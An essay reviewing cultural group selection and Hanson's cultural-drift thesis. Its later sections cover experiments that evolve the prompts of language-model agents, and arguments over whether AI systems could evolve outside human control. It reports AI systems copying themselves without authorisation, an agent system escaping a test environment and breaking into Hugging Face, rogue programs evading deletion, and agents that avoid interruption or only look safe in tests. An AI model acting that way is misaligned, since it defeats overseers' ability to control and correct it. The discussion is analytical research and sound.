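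Trusting people might choose competitive industries, so Francois and colleagues also looked for changes in competition that workers had not chosen. From the 1970s, American states lifted restrictions on out-of-state banks at different times. Credit became easier to get, and more firms opened and closed. Trust stayed flat for three years after a state's reform and then began to rise. They estimate a rise of 1.6 percentage points a year relative to the state's earlier trend, which would be very large if it lasted a decade. German workers surveyed repeatedly over several years also became more trusting when their industry became more competitive.

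The banking reforms are the best evidence here that more rivalry between groups makes their members more cooperative, or at least more trusting. But easier credit could also have raised trust in other ways, such as by making jobs more secure. And the figures can't show whether trust rose because firms with uncooperative staff went bankrupt, because other firms copied the successful ones, or because competition gave workers better reasons to cooperate.

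The laboratory part of the study illustrates this last possibility. *Outside competition breeds more trust among coworkers* (2018) describes a game in which players met in pairs with €10 each and could pay into a shared pool. The experimenters increased the pool by half and divided it equally, so each euro paid in returned only €0.75 to the person who paid it. Contributions fell over the rounds, as they usually do. In another version, a pair received its pool only if it had paid in at least as much as a second, randomly chosen pair. In this version, contributions were higher and did not decline.

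A selfish player might behave in the same way. Suppose all four players pay in €6 and each ends up with €13. In the ordinary game, a player who pays in €5 instead ends up with €13.25. In the competitive game, that player's pair loses and the player is left with €5. Paying in nothing leaves €10, still less than €13. In this example, rivalry makes it in the player's interest to keep paying in €6, without any group having to be replaced.

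Other experiments have the same limitation. In *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, Eckel, Fatas and colleagues (2016) removed the lowest-earning groups from the game and found very high contributions, but players who know about such a rule can act on it in advance. In *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, competition raised contributions even though the groups re-formed every round and had no lasting norms to pass on. Rebers and Koopmans point out that only direct conflict predicts that people will behave differently when a rival is present. If norms spread by growth or imitation, people should follow them with or without a rival.

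Cooperation that people adopt because a rival threatens them should fade soon after the threat does, but a norm that spread through past competition could last much longer, especially if members enforce it. Francois and colleagues interpret the theory more strictly, holding that free riders always threaten cooperative groups, so cooperation can continue only where groups still compete. Their data show more trust where there is more competition, but that is far from showing that trust would vanish without it.

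### Do societies meet the conditions for selection?

Supporters of cultural group selection set out their evidence at length in 2016, drawing 27 commentaries. One argued that no evidence shows the process explains human cooperation. Another argued that self-interested people can create and maintain institutions that serve the group, much as Krasnow and colleagues' simulated punishers did. A third objected that cultural differences between places do not prove that distinct groups exist for selection to act on.

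According to *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, the philosopher Kim Sterelny argued in 2024 that forager societies lack the kind of competing groups that group selection requires. Forager bands constantly exchange members and hardly differ from one another. Larger groups that share a language do differ, but they do not act as units. Each community also competes with only a few others and lasts a long time, so selection among communities has few opportunities to operate, yet people adapted to new surroundings quite quickly.

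Sterelny also objects that a cultural trait has no clear parent, because people learn a skill from several others and from their own experience. He allows that cultural group selection may have played a part, but probably a minor one.

Sterelny's objections are strongest against intricate customs that would need many rounds of selection to build. They matter less if punishment has already made several norms stable, because competition then only has to favour one of them, and weak selection is enough for that. They also apply less to modern firms, which are numerous, have fairly clear boundaries and often fail. But his doubts still count against the view that humanity relied on a powerful selection process until recently. If cultural group selection was always minor, its decline cannot have done much damage.

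If competition between groups did not produce useful customs, something else must have. In 2026, researchers debated an account called "subjective selection", in which people keep the practices that seem useful for their own goals and drop the rest. No group has to fail for this to happen. For example, villagers who notice that their irrigation rule leaves the fields dry can change it.

Some commentators replied that subjective selection may be part of how group selection works, since people who copy a successful neighbour are also judging what is useful. Others asked whose judgement counts, because powerful people can keep rules that suit only them. Another problem is that people learn their goals from their culture. Judging by results can help them correct a bad means to a goal, but it does not help them notice when the goal itself has changed into one that endangers the group. It also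 works poorly for harm that takes generations to appear.

### Hanson's first premise: there are fewer cultures

Robin Hanson thinks that cultural group selection was the main source of human progress and that it has nearly stopped. He says in the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift* that "humanity's superpower is cultural evolution, and we broke it". He uses the term "cultural drift" for the resulting movement of norms away from what helps a society survive.

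In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson compares a culture to a car that stays on the road only if the driver can see and steer well enough for its speed. He argues that cultures need enough variety and enough selection to keep up with changes in their surroundings and their own random changes. He thinks they had enough of both 300 years ago, when there were hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures. Nation states forced these into a few hundred national cultures, and elites around the world have since merged into what he describes as a single dominant culture.

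Critics can point to the variety that remains. In surveys that Handley and Mathew cite, when the United States and China are compared with other countries, differences between countries account for 10% to 20% of the variation in values, about the same share as between the Kenyan peoples. Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026), in *Cultural Evolution*, find that societies whose distant ancestors were more diverse still have more varied norms and attitudes, even though shared norms and surroundings have made people more alike.

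Hanson answers that total variety is the wrong measure. He accepts that people vary freely in what they can change individually, and that innovation in technology and business has never been faster. He worries about norms that someone can't change without serious disadvantage. A woman who wants to marry at 20 and have five children can do so, but she may fall behind friends who spend those years at university, and few men her age may want to join her. He argues that such norms define a culture as certain features define a species, and that selection on them requires many separate cultures.

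This makes the premise easier to defend but harder to test, because nobody has listed the norms that belong to the world culture. National differences in surveys do not refute the premise if the countries share the norms that matter most.

### Weaker selection and faster change

Hanson's second premise is that selection among cultures has weakened. War, famine and disease used to destroy cultures that had gone wrong, and their neighbours took over the land. Because people are now richer, healthier and more peaceful, cultures rarely die out. In his view, the main selection left comes from differences in birth rates, which take centuries to have much effect.

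Selection continues among families, firms and subcultures even when rivalry between societies declines. Francois and colleagues' evidence suggests that competition among firms can even affect how people treat one another. But firms do not compete over everything a society needs. If one firm makes it easy for its staff to raise children, it pays for this itself, while the children may grow up to work for any firm. All firms share the benefit, so competition among them does not favour the one that paid.

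Hanson wants more room for such competition. In the interview about cultural drift, he argued that investors neglect the distant future partly because the law stopped foundations from reinvesting all their returns indefinitely. Without that restriction, he says, such funds would grow until interest rates fell to the growth rate of the economy, and their owners would then care about events centuries ahead. They could profit from building up families and schools whose returns come late. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* expresses doubt that voters would accept profit-seeking in areas like marriage and child-rearing.

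Imitation also continues, since people everywhere copy those with high status. Hanson replies that the traits that confer status are part of the culture and can drift. If long education brings status, people will copy the educated, and long education will spread whether or not it helps a society to last.

The third premise is that cultures change faster than they used to. Hanson notes that the world economy now doubles in less than 20 years, whereas the population once took about a thousand years to double. He adds that modern societies admire activists who change norms, mostly for reasons unrelated to the society's survival.

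In a later post, *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, Hanson argues that errors in copying values also contribute to drift. As the world changes faster, people increasingly inherit abstract values instead of detailed rules and rituals. Abstract values are more useful in new situations, but people have to infer them from what others do, and each person infers something slightly different. If 100 people make independent errors of about 10 units each, their average is off by only about 1 unit, but if all 100 take their values from the same film and misread it in the same way, their average is off by the full 10 units. Hanson thinks much modern culture spreads through such shared sources. He concedes that drift might have been worse if people had kept to detailed rules, which would have gone out of date.

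### Is it really drift?

Several of Hanson's readers object that the changes he describes have a direction. Random drift would lead some societies to have fewer children and others more, and societies would become more religious as often as they became less so. If norms move the same way in many places, these readers argue, something other than drift must be causing it. One reader suggested selection at a lower level, in which individuals or organisations gain by acting against the interest of the larger group.

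Hanson includes both kinds of change in his definition, writing in *Our Big Oops* that some norms wander unpredictably while others revert to what comes naturally to people. On his account, competition among farming societies had pushed their members to work harder, fight more, have more children and control themselves. Once that pressure eased, people moved back towards the habits of foragers, with more leisure, travel, promiscuity and democracy.

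That reversion is mutation bias or, where people who give up a demanding norm do better, selection within the group. The objection therefore doesn't refute his conclusion, but it changes what might help. Better copying or more varied sources would reduce random errors, but a norm that people abandon because it is a burden needs to be enforced or made less burdensome.

Another reader asks whether the change might be good. People from 1500 would be horrified that women vote and own land, and their idea of a healthy culture is no reason to regret this. Hanson replies to such doubts that a culture must last to achieve anything else in the long run. This shows that a culture needs to survive, but not that every norm that once helped a society survive is worth reviving. Hanson himself counts war and domination among the things that have declined.

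### Falling fertility as a test case

Hanson lists many possible results of cultural drift, including mental illness, drug addiction, overcomplicated law, and excessive spending on education and medicine. Most of these have other plausible causes, and it is unclear whether they threaten a society's survival. Low fertility is his main case because its connection to survival is simple. A population in which couples average 1.5 children shrinks by about a quarter each generation without immigration.

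Unlike most group-survival goals, having children involves no genetic sacrifice, because people who have more children leave more descendants. Selection within a single society ought to favour them. But norms also pass between unrelated people. Someone with few children has more time to teach, write or lead, and so may influence more of other people's children.

Suppose couples with a large-family norm have three children and other couples have one. A fraction m of the children from large families switch to the small-family norm, and nobody switches the other way. After enough generations, the population settles into the following pattern.

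| Children of large families who switch (m) | People with the large-family norm | Average children per couple | Population change per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 2.7 | +35% |
| 20% | 70% | 2.4 | +20% |
| 33% | 50% | 2.0 | none |
| 50% | 25% | 1.5 | −25% |
| 70% | 0% | 1.0 | −50% |

Couples with the large-family norm have three times as many children as other couples in every row, yet the population shrinks if more than a third of those children switch. Selection and faulty copying oppose each other here, as in mutation–selection balance. If few children switch, a society can recover its fertility through differences among its own families, without competition from other societies. Even a large difference in births cannot keep the norm common if many switch.

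Hanson expects recovery to come from groups whose children rarely leave because they are kept apart from the surrounding culture. His examples are the Amish and the Haredim (ultra-Orthodox Jews), both of which he says have been doubling every 20 years. At that rate, a group of 400,000, roughly the number of Amish in North America, would reach eight billion after about 290 years. If an additional fifth of each generation left, it would take about 385 years, and if an additional 58% left, the group would stop growing.

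Nobody knows whether such groups could keep their members for that long. They now depend on a larger society for markets, medicine and defence. One reply to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* predicts that as they grow, liberal branches will split off and come to resemble today's majority. Hanson similarly thinks that if the Amish or Haredim came to dominate the world, they would eventually become rich and peaceful, build a world culture of their own, and start to drift too.

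According to the original post, it is unclear why any of this is a problem, because selection is doing what Hanson wants when a culture with too few children gives way to one with more. Hanson replied in the comments that people value things about their culture that would be lost, and compared them to Romans who had reason to prevent the Christian takeover. He added that the present culture is global, so its fall would do damage almost everywhere.

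His answer is reasonable, but it changes what the argument supports. He has said that humanity would not go extinct. So low fertility may show that a dominant culture can lose a norm it needs when it faces little competition, but it is not an example of a species, or even a whole population, dying out for lack of rivals. It is also unclear whether fertility fell because selection weakened. Contraception and rising incomes changed what people could choose, and a culture facing strong rivals might have responded to them in the same way. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing societies that had the same technology and wealth but faced different amounts of competition.

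### How bad a decline would be

Hanson expects the world economy to shrink along with the population, and innovation to almost stop for centuries, because fewer people produce fewer ideas. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* otherwise largely agrees with him but calls this the weakest part of his case. The economist Charles Jones, who built one of the models Hanson relies on, has written that its results are not a forecast. The essay adds that a few unusual places and periods produced most past innovation, so population size alone is a poor guide to innovation.

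Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who developed much of the theory that Hanson uses, are also less worried. In an interview quoted in the essay, they argue that universities and other specialised institutions have made innovation depend less on population size. Boyd said ten billion is a lot of people and he would be more worried if there were only 100,000. Hanson replied that Boyd probably did not know the relevant economics.

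Hanson agreed that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going but doubted it would arrive within the 50 to 100 years he thought remained. The essay calls this pessimistic given recent progress in AI, which has been fast enough to make the doubt hard to maintain. However, more innovation would not by itself restore any norm, and it could make the surroundings change even faster.

Restoring rivalry among cultures would be harder. One of Hanson's suggestions is to divide the world into many small, inward-looking groups, but he admits this would be difficult to enforce and would slow innovation. According to *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, milder versions would probably fail. If a government paid for new communities to form, most of their children would join the majority culture unless the communities were very closed, and most people distrust closed communities. Hanson also thinks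 AIs could add to the selection among cultures, but only if they were free to develop cultures independently of human ones.

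## AI agents under selection

Experimenters can copy, alter and delete AI agents, so they can observe selection in hours instead of centuries. Most of these agents run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text how to write, reason and use software. Each agent has a system prompt, a standing instruction that describes its role, and a new agent can inherit an altered copy of a successful agent's prompt. This provides variation, inheritance and unequal success, even if the underlying model never changes.

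### A market for arithmetic

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had 20 agents answer one arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds. All ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one version of the market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In another, there were no fines, but agents paid 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote.

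Agents whose balance fell below zero left the market. To replace each one, the researchers randomly picked one of the five most profitable survivors and had the model rewrite that survivor's prompt with some variation. In a third version, without selection, two random agents left each round and the newcomers inherited from random parents. Each version ran ten times.

| Market | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
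|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

With fines, an agent breaks even if 80% of its answers are right. With a charge per token, it breaks even at 100 tokens per answer. An agent that writes 309 tokens goes bankrupt in its fifth round, while one that writes 160 lasts until its seventeenth. Selection therefore delayed bankruptcy, although an agent writing the final average of 160 tokens was still losing money.

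Accuracy collapsed in the second market because selection favored short answers, and the model gets long multiplications right more often when it writes out the steps. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82. By the last rounds, prompts in the market with fines included phrases like "Double-check your calculations", and prompts in the other market included "Do not write a single word". The agents did not know the payment rules, got no feedback and remembered nothing between rounds, so they could not have planned these changes.

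The rise from 38% to 67% without selection was not statistically significant, but it may reflect a mutation bias in which the model tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. If so, rewriting alone could account for about half of the rise in the market with fines. It cannot explain the collapse in the other market, where selection worked against any such bias.

Each market in this experiment held a single population, so no groups competed. Members competed only over whose prompt newcomers would copy. This alone was enough to spread accuracy when errors led to bankruptcy and to destroy it when they did not. A real service that is right 10% of the time would soon lose its customers, but here the payments continued. If customers could move to a rival market, competition between markets might restore accuracy. Customers could also check the answers and refuse to pay for wrong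 ones, which would make accuracy profitable within a single market.

The experiment used one model and one kind of problem, and the researchers adjusted some settings in a pilot. It shows what selection can do to agents, but not how often real markets will have this effect.

### One table or many

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a game that allows a more direct comparison between a single group and several. Six players try to prevent a disaster. Each starts with 40 units and puts 0, 2 or 4 of them into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, the disaster wipes out everyone's savings with probability p.

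Suppose p is 90%. Five players each contribute their fair share of 20 units, while the sixth contributes 2 units a round but skips the last round. The pool ends at 118, 2 units short of the target. The five players each have 20 units left and the sixth has 22, but they have only a 10% chance of keeping them, so on average the sixth gets 2.2 units and the others get 2. Contributing 2 units in the last round would have guaranteed the sixth player 20, so skipping it lowered that player's average payoff by almost 18 units but still left it with more than the others.

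If, going into the last round, the pool needed one more round of fair shares to reach its target, the Chinese model Qwen3-235B contributed nothing in 92% of cases, whereas Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did so in 0.1%.

Huynh and colleagues measured how much five models earned at mixed tables, then calculated which model would spread if agents tended to copy those that earned more. In a population of six, all at one table, selection favoured Qwen3-235B. At a risk of 90%, groups reached the target in 47% of games under this selection, compared with 76% if a model was chosen at random. In a population of 30, whose members met at randomly formed tables, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite when the risk was 50% or 90%. A population of seven or eight was enough to shift selection from Qwen to Gemini.

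This follows from the Price equation. With a single table there is no variation between groups, so selection depends only on the advantage of 2.2 over 2. With many tables, agents that ruin their own table also have to compete with agents that kept 20 units at a successful one. The tables only have to differ, and contributing has to raise the contributor's own payoff, as the last 2 units do when they complete the pool. Tables do not need to die out or found new ones.

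At a risk of 10%, Qwen3-235B won in populations of both sizes. The winners also changed when selection was weak or when the researchers left out one of the models. They did not copy any agents, so the result is a prediction from measured payoffs.

### Groups of four and groups of 64

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 people who each choose an AI assistant and tell it to act either selfishly or for the collective good. Three models had written thousands of strategies in advance, as short programs that could respond to what other players did. The users played 20-round games in random groups, then each compared themselves with a random peer. Success affected imitation only mildly. Even with the largest possible gap in payoffs, a user copied a more successful peer 73% of the time and a less successful one 27%.

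The table shows the results after 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% at the worst total payoff the game allows and 100% at the best.

| Game | Group size | Users with the collective instruction | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Public good | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Preventing a disaster | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 4 | 56% | 91% |
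| Shared resource | 64 | 19% | 15% |

Users occasionally switched instructions at random, which alone would keep each instruction at 50%. Selection therefore acted against the collective instruction in every case except the shared resource with groups of four.

Willis and colleagues think group selection probably explains why small groups did better in the public good and shared resource games. With only four members, some groups consist entirely of collective players by chance, and these groups do very well. But when groups form at random, unconditional contributors become more common only if the benefit divided by the cost exceeds the group size. In the public good game, a contributor gives up 1 unit and adds 2 to the pool, so the ratio is 2, which is less than the group size of 4. Reciprocity is probably another reason, because many strategies contributed only if enough others had done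 so in the previous round, and this works better in small groups. Some strategies written under the selfish instruction also cooperated, especially Gemini's.

No agent in this simulation was eliminated, and every game began with a full resource. The low welfare in large groups therefore shows that imitation can make a population poor, but the model could not test whether a population would die out.

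Huynh and colleagues mention a June 2026 experiment by Luis Celiktemel and others that applied selection directly to prompts. The prompts ended up defecting under selection among individuals but stayed cooperative under selection among groups. This is evidence that competition between groups can be sufficient to maintain cooperation, but not that it is necessary.

### Cooperation without rival groups

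Several populations of AI agents have kept cooperating without competition between groups. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had agents play a game where they could donate resources to one another. After each of ten generations, the top-earning half survived, and new agents devised their strategies after getting advice from the survivors. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o, and showed no reliable rise among those built on Gemini 1.5.

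The selection rule was the same each time, so the differences in outcome came from the model. Vallinder and Hughes could not tell how much of the change came from selection rather than from mutation bias in how new agents wrote their strategies.

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* describes 50 GPT-4o agents whose prompts evolved over 100 generations of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Cooperation lasted in every network the researchers tried, but its stability depended heavily on who was connected to whom. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also reports that a bias towards cooperation persisted under selection among 12 agents. It does not establish whether the smaller population or the way selection worked explains the difference from Willis and colleagues' result.

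Mutation bias may help keep cooperation stable. Suppose defectors leave 5% more copies than cooperators, but a tenth of the prompts that a model writes for defectors' offspring turn out cooperative. While defectors are rare, the ratio of defectors to cooperators is then multiplied each round by 1.05 × 0.9, or about 0.95, so defectors become rarer even though selection favours them. In most of the biological examples, copying errors weaken a useful trait, but a language model that leans towards cooperation could keep restoring it.

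In Huynh and colleagues' game, four of the five AI models contributed to the pool even when there was no risk of catastrophe and contributing could only lower their payoff. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned in training to contribute their share unless told otherwise.

A model's habit of cooperating may be easy to undo. Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed 18 units at zero risk under a neutrally worded prompt, but only 0.3 after the researchers added a sentence saying that only its own final payoff mattered. If prompts evolve and selfish ones earn more, a sentence like this could spread. Whether cooperation survives would then depend on how often the model removes the sentence when it rewrites a prompt.

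Punishment also affects cooperation among AI agents. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), a preliminary study, defectors took over a population by the second round of the simulation when the experimenters had not specified how much a punished defector would lose.

### Agents that know they have rivals

Describing a rivalry in a prompt can change how language models behave, even without selection. Simulations by Efferson and colleagues suggested that repeated interactions and competition between groups sustain cooperation best when combined. Tonini and Galke (2025) tested this combination on language models in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*. Six copies of one model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in three kinds of tournament. In the first, each agent played all the others for a personal score. In the second, two teams of three competed, and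 agents played only members of the other team. The third also had two teams, but agents played their teammates as well as their opponents.

| Model | Repeated play only | Team competition only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi4 | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito | 50% | 59% | 55% |

The percentages are the share of moves on which agents cooperated. Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated most in the combined tournament, as Tonini and Galke had predicted. Cogito cooperated most when teams competed and teammates never met, but it did worst on questions about the game, so its choices may not have been strategic.

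The prompts explain much of the pattern. In the combined tournament, agents had instructions to seek "the highest group and personal score". A pair earns 6 points in total if both agents cooperate, 5 if only one does, and 2 if neither does, so an agent seeking the highest group score should cooperate with its teammates. Only the combined tournament included matches between teammates, which made up 6 of its 15 matches. Tonini and Galke found that most of the increase came from these matches.

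Qwen3 and Phi4 also cooperated more on the first move of the combined tournament, before agents knew whom they were playing. Qwen3 cooperated 39% of the time, compared with 27% under repeated play and 26% under team competition. The higher rates may not reflect general friendliness, because an unknown partner had a 40% chance of being a teammate in the combined tournament but no chance when agents met only the other team.

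This experiment tests how models respond to rivalry, not what selection between groups preserves, because the models stayed fixed and no agent inherited anything from another. It resembles the games in which people contribute more when another team can see the score. Agents that cooperate because their instructions mention a rival may stop cooperating when the instructions change, whereas a prompt that selection has made common might keep its effect longer.

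### Scarcity and survival

Language models can behave as if trying to survive even without an evolutionary history of their own. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, placed 16 agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a grid where they could gather food, move, trade, rest, train or attack one another. Each turn used up some of an agent's food, and agents that ran out died. The prompts gave no advice on strategy.

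| Food used per turn | Trades | Attacks | Survivors | Turns played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two games) | 11 and 12 | 76 and 85 | 3 and 4 | 60 |
| 4 | 12 | 63 | 2 | 60 |
| 5 | 29 | 61 | 2 | 60 |
| 6 | 16 | 39 | 1 | 58 |
| 7 | 8 | 19 | 1 | 20 |

Pasichnyk concludes that moderate scarcity encourages cooperation most. The evidence is weak because the peak in cooperation comes from a single game. The drop at the highest pressure is also largely due to the game's length. Agents made 0.4 trades per turn at that pressure, close to the 0.48 at the peak, but nearly all of them were dead after 20 turns.

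Agents attacked one another under every level of scarcity, and even in the easiest games at least 12 of the 16 died. Pasichnyk also cites an earlier study in which agents based on GPT-4o and Gemini had attack rates above 80% when resources were scarce. Nothing carried over between games, so selection among the agents cannot have produced this behaviour. It probably came from human writing in the training data, which includes many accounts of people fighting over food.

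A group's survival can depend as much on its members' skill as on their good intentions. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes societies of agents that harvest a shared resource and propose norms for using it. Among larger models, societies that started out altruistic lasted longer than selfish ones. Societies of smaller models overharvested early and collapsed whatever their starting attitude. Given more time to adapt, they often lasted longer if they started out selfish, because altruistic agents sometimes harvested so little that they starved. A disposition to make sacrifices for the group is therefore not always the same as a goal of group survival.

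*Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a society of hunter-gatherers who can hunt, share food, rob, fight and have offspring. An agent's type determines whether it cares about itself, its relatives, those who return its concern, or everyone, and its offspring always inherit that type. Across 20 runs, selection strongly disfavoured the selfish type, while the two types with the widest concern had the most stable survival.

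This happened without competition between societies, but cooperation often benefited the individual, since agents that hunted together succeeded more often and shared the danger. Because the researchers had instructed every agent to value survival and reproduction, the simulation can show which moral outlook helps such agents, but not that selection would give them a wish to survive in the first place.

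### Breeders and ecosystems

In experiments, researchers decide which agents get copied. People disagree about whether developers will keep that control over deployed AI, and about what selection will favour if they lose it. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, a 2023 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, argues that AI systems will eventually meet Lewontin's conditions for selection outside the laboratory and that this will favour selfish behaviour. OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever had already predicted that if AI is not programmed correctly, evolution would favour systems that "prioritize their own survival above all else".

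The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich quote Sutskever in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) and argue that domestication is a better comparison. Wolves had to survive by themselves, but people decided which dogs would breed and chose friendly, obedient ones. Developers similarly choose which AI systems to keep. Boudry adds in *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, the summary of a talk, that even a fierce race between developers is unlikely to make AIs selfish or hungry for power. But he and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

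In an April 2026 *PNAS* paper, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels similarly distinguished "breeder" scenarios from "ecosystem" scenarios, according to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They expect cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation in ecosystem scenarios, because experiments with very simple self-copying programs have produced all of these.

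The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* also reports doubts that breeders can stay in control. The argument is that breeding cows for milk or sheep for wool does not make the animals better at escaping, but breeding AI for intelligence may. Pilgrim and colleagues' market shows how such a side effect can arise, because selection on one trait also changed another linked to it. It does not show that intelligence and disobedience are linked as accuracy and token use were.

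Another argument is that imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a rogue program makes 60 copies of itself each week and then stops running, and security teams delete 99% of the copies. Each program leaves 0.6 surviving copies on average, so the line dies out. A variant that the teams miss twice as often leaves 1.2 and grows by 20% a week. Imperfect control can therefore work, but only if it keeps every variant, including those the teams have not yet seen, below an average of one surviving copy per program.

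### How close the danger is

In July 2026, Boudry argued in a reply to the *PNAS* paper that it overstates how close AI is to a dangerous kind of evolution. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that even controlled breeding can go wrong. Developers increasingly have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. For example, if a model fails once in a million tasks, there is a 90% chance that 100,000 test tasks would not reveal the failure, but a billion tasks after release would produce about a thousand failures.

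In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry points out that dog breeders also judged animals by their behaviour and appearance for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. This is a fair reply to the claim that breeding requires understanding the mechanism. It is less convincing about rare failures, because a dangerous dog can bite only a few people, while a flaw in a popular model is present in every copy.

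Müller and colleagues also cite evidence that AI systems have copied themselves without explicit instructions, and have made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They accept that this copying did not result from evolution but think it could lead to an ecosystem scenario. Self-copying would become evolution if the copies differed in heritable ways that affected how many copies they left.

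Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides are closer in practice than their exchange suggests. They disagree more about broader precautions. Müller and colleagues think the possible collapse of society justifies planning for the worst outcome that experts consider plausible. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm and gives opposition to nuclear power as an example.

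Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until it can be measured. They propose assessing whether the whole system around a model can evolve, as well as what the model itself can do. This makes sense because agents in several of the experiments evolved through their prompts while the model stayed the same.

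### Prompts, models and firms

Predictions about what selection will favour depend on what is being copied. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* lists system prompts, user prompts and whole models among the things that developers already improve through repeated variation and selection. Firms also compete, and their success affects which models remain in use.

| What is selected | What decides its success | What selection would favour |
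|---|---|---|
| Prompt | earnings or test scores | behaviour that earns or scores well |
| Model | developers' and customers' choices | usefulness, and looking safe in tests |
| Firm | revenue, investment and regulation | survival of the firm |
| Self-copying program | how many copies it makes and keeps running | its own survival and spread |

Only the self-copying program in the last row is directly rewarded for preserving itself. In the other rows, self-preservation spreads only if it improves something else that people select for. For example, an agent that avoids interruption might finish more tasks, so developers who looked only at finished tasks would favour such agents without meaning to. They could prevent this by testing whether agents accept interruption and rejecting those that do not.

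Firms often stay in business by replacing their old models, so competition between firms does not straightforwardly favour self-preserving AI systems. If a model resisted replacement at its owner's expense, the firm would do worse than rivals with more compliant models. Competition between firms would then limit a harmful trait within firms, much as competition between groups can limit defection.

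This protection covers only harm that falls on the firm itself. If a firm spends money to make a worldwide catastrophe less likely, its rivals benefit equally and keep their money. Selection among firms then favors those that skip the precaution, for the same reason that cooperators declined when groups A and B shared one pool. Regulation could change the payoffs by requiring all firms to take the precaution or fining those that do not.

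### Would AI systems acquire survival goals?

Boudry argues that a system has interests of its own only if its future copies depend on what it does. Genes meet this condition because those that help their bearers reproduce become more common. In his view, a deployed language model does not, since successful deception would not give it more descendants. He therefore thinks models trained on human writing may imitate deceptive people but do not deceive for their own benefit.

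Some AI agents do meet his condition. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, a prompt's future copies depended on how its agent performed, yet no survival goal appeared. The prompts that spread were instructions to be careful or to be brief, and none of the published examples mentions avoiding bankruptcy. However, the runs were short, and the agents could protect themselves only by answering differently. A longer experiment in which agents could hide, copy themselves or influence the choice of survivors would be a better test.

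Harm does not require a survival goal either. Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao say so in the title of their 2026 *Philosophy of Science* article, "Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous". For example, the agents that gave 90% wrong answers had no interest in their own survival, but they were useless to their customers because of what the market paid for.

Dangerous behaviour can also arise without selection. A reader of Boudry's essay saw self-preservation in an incident in which an agent system built on OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the incident is weak evidence that AI systems want to survive, because an agent might also steal credentials and evade detection to finish a task.

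If self-copying programs did spread freely, selection would favour the survival of each line of copies, not necessarily that of the whole population. A program that used up computers faster than its rivals could spread even if it damaged the network they all needed. Boudry finds it somewhat reassuring that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But Kerr's viruses evolved to exploit their hosts more aggressively when migration was not local, and software can reach almost any connected computer.

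Müller, Steels and Szathmáry therefore want humans to keep "absolute and complete" central control over the reproduction of AI systems. This would prevent an ecosystem from forming, but only if it covered every country and every developer, since one release outside that control could be enough to start one.

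## A single power with no rivals

A state that conquers all its neighbours removes the rivals most likely to defeat it, so competition between states can end itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a "singleton", which he defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy. A world government or an AI system that controlled the world could be a singleton. If group-survival goals last only where groups compete, a singleton should eventually lose them.

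### How competition between states can end

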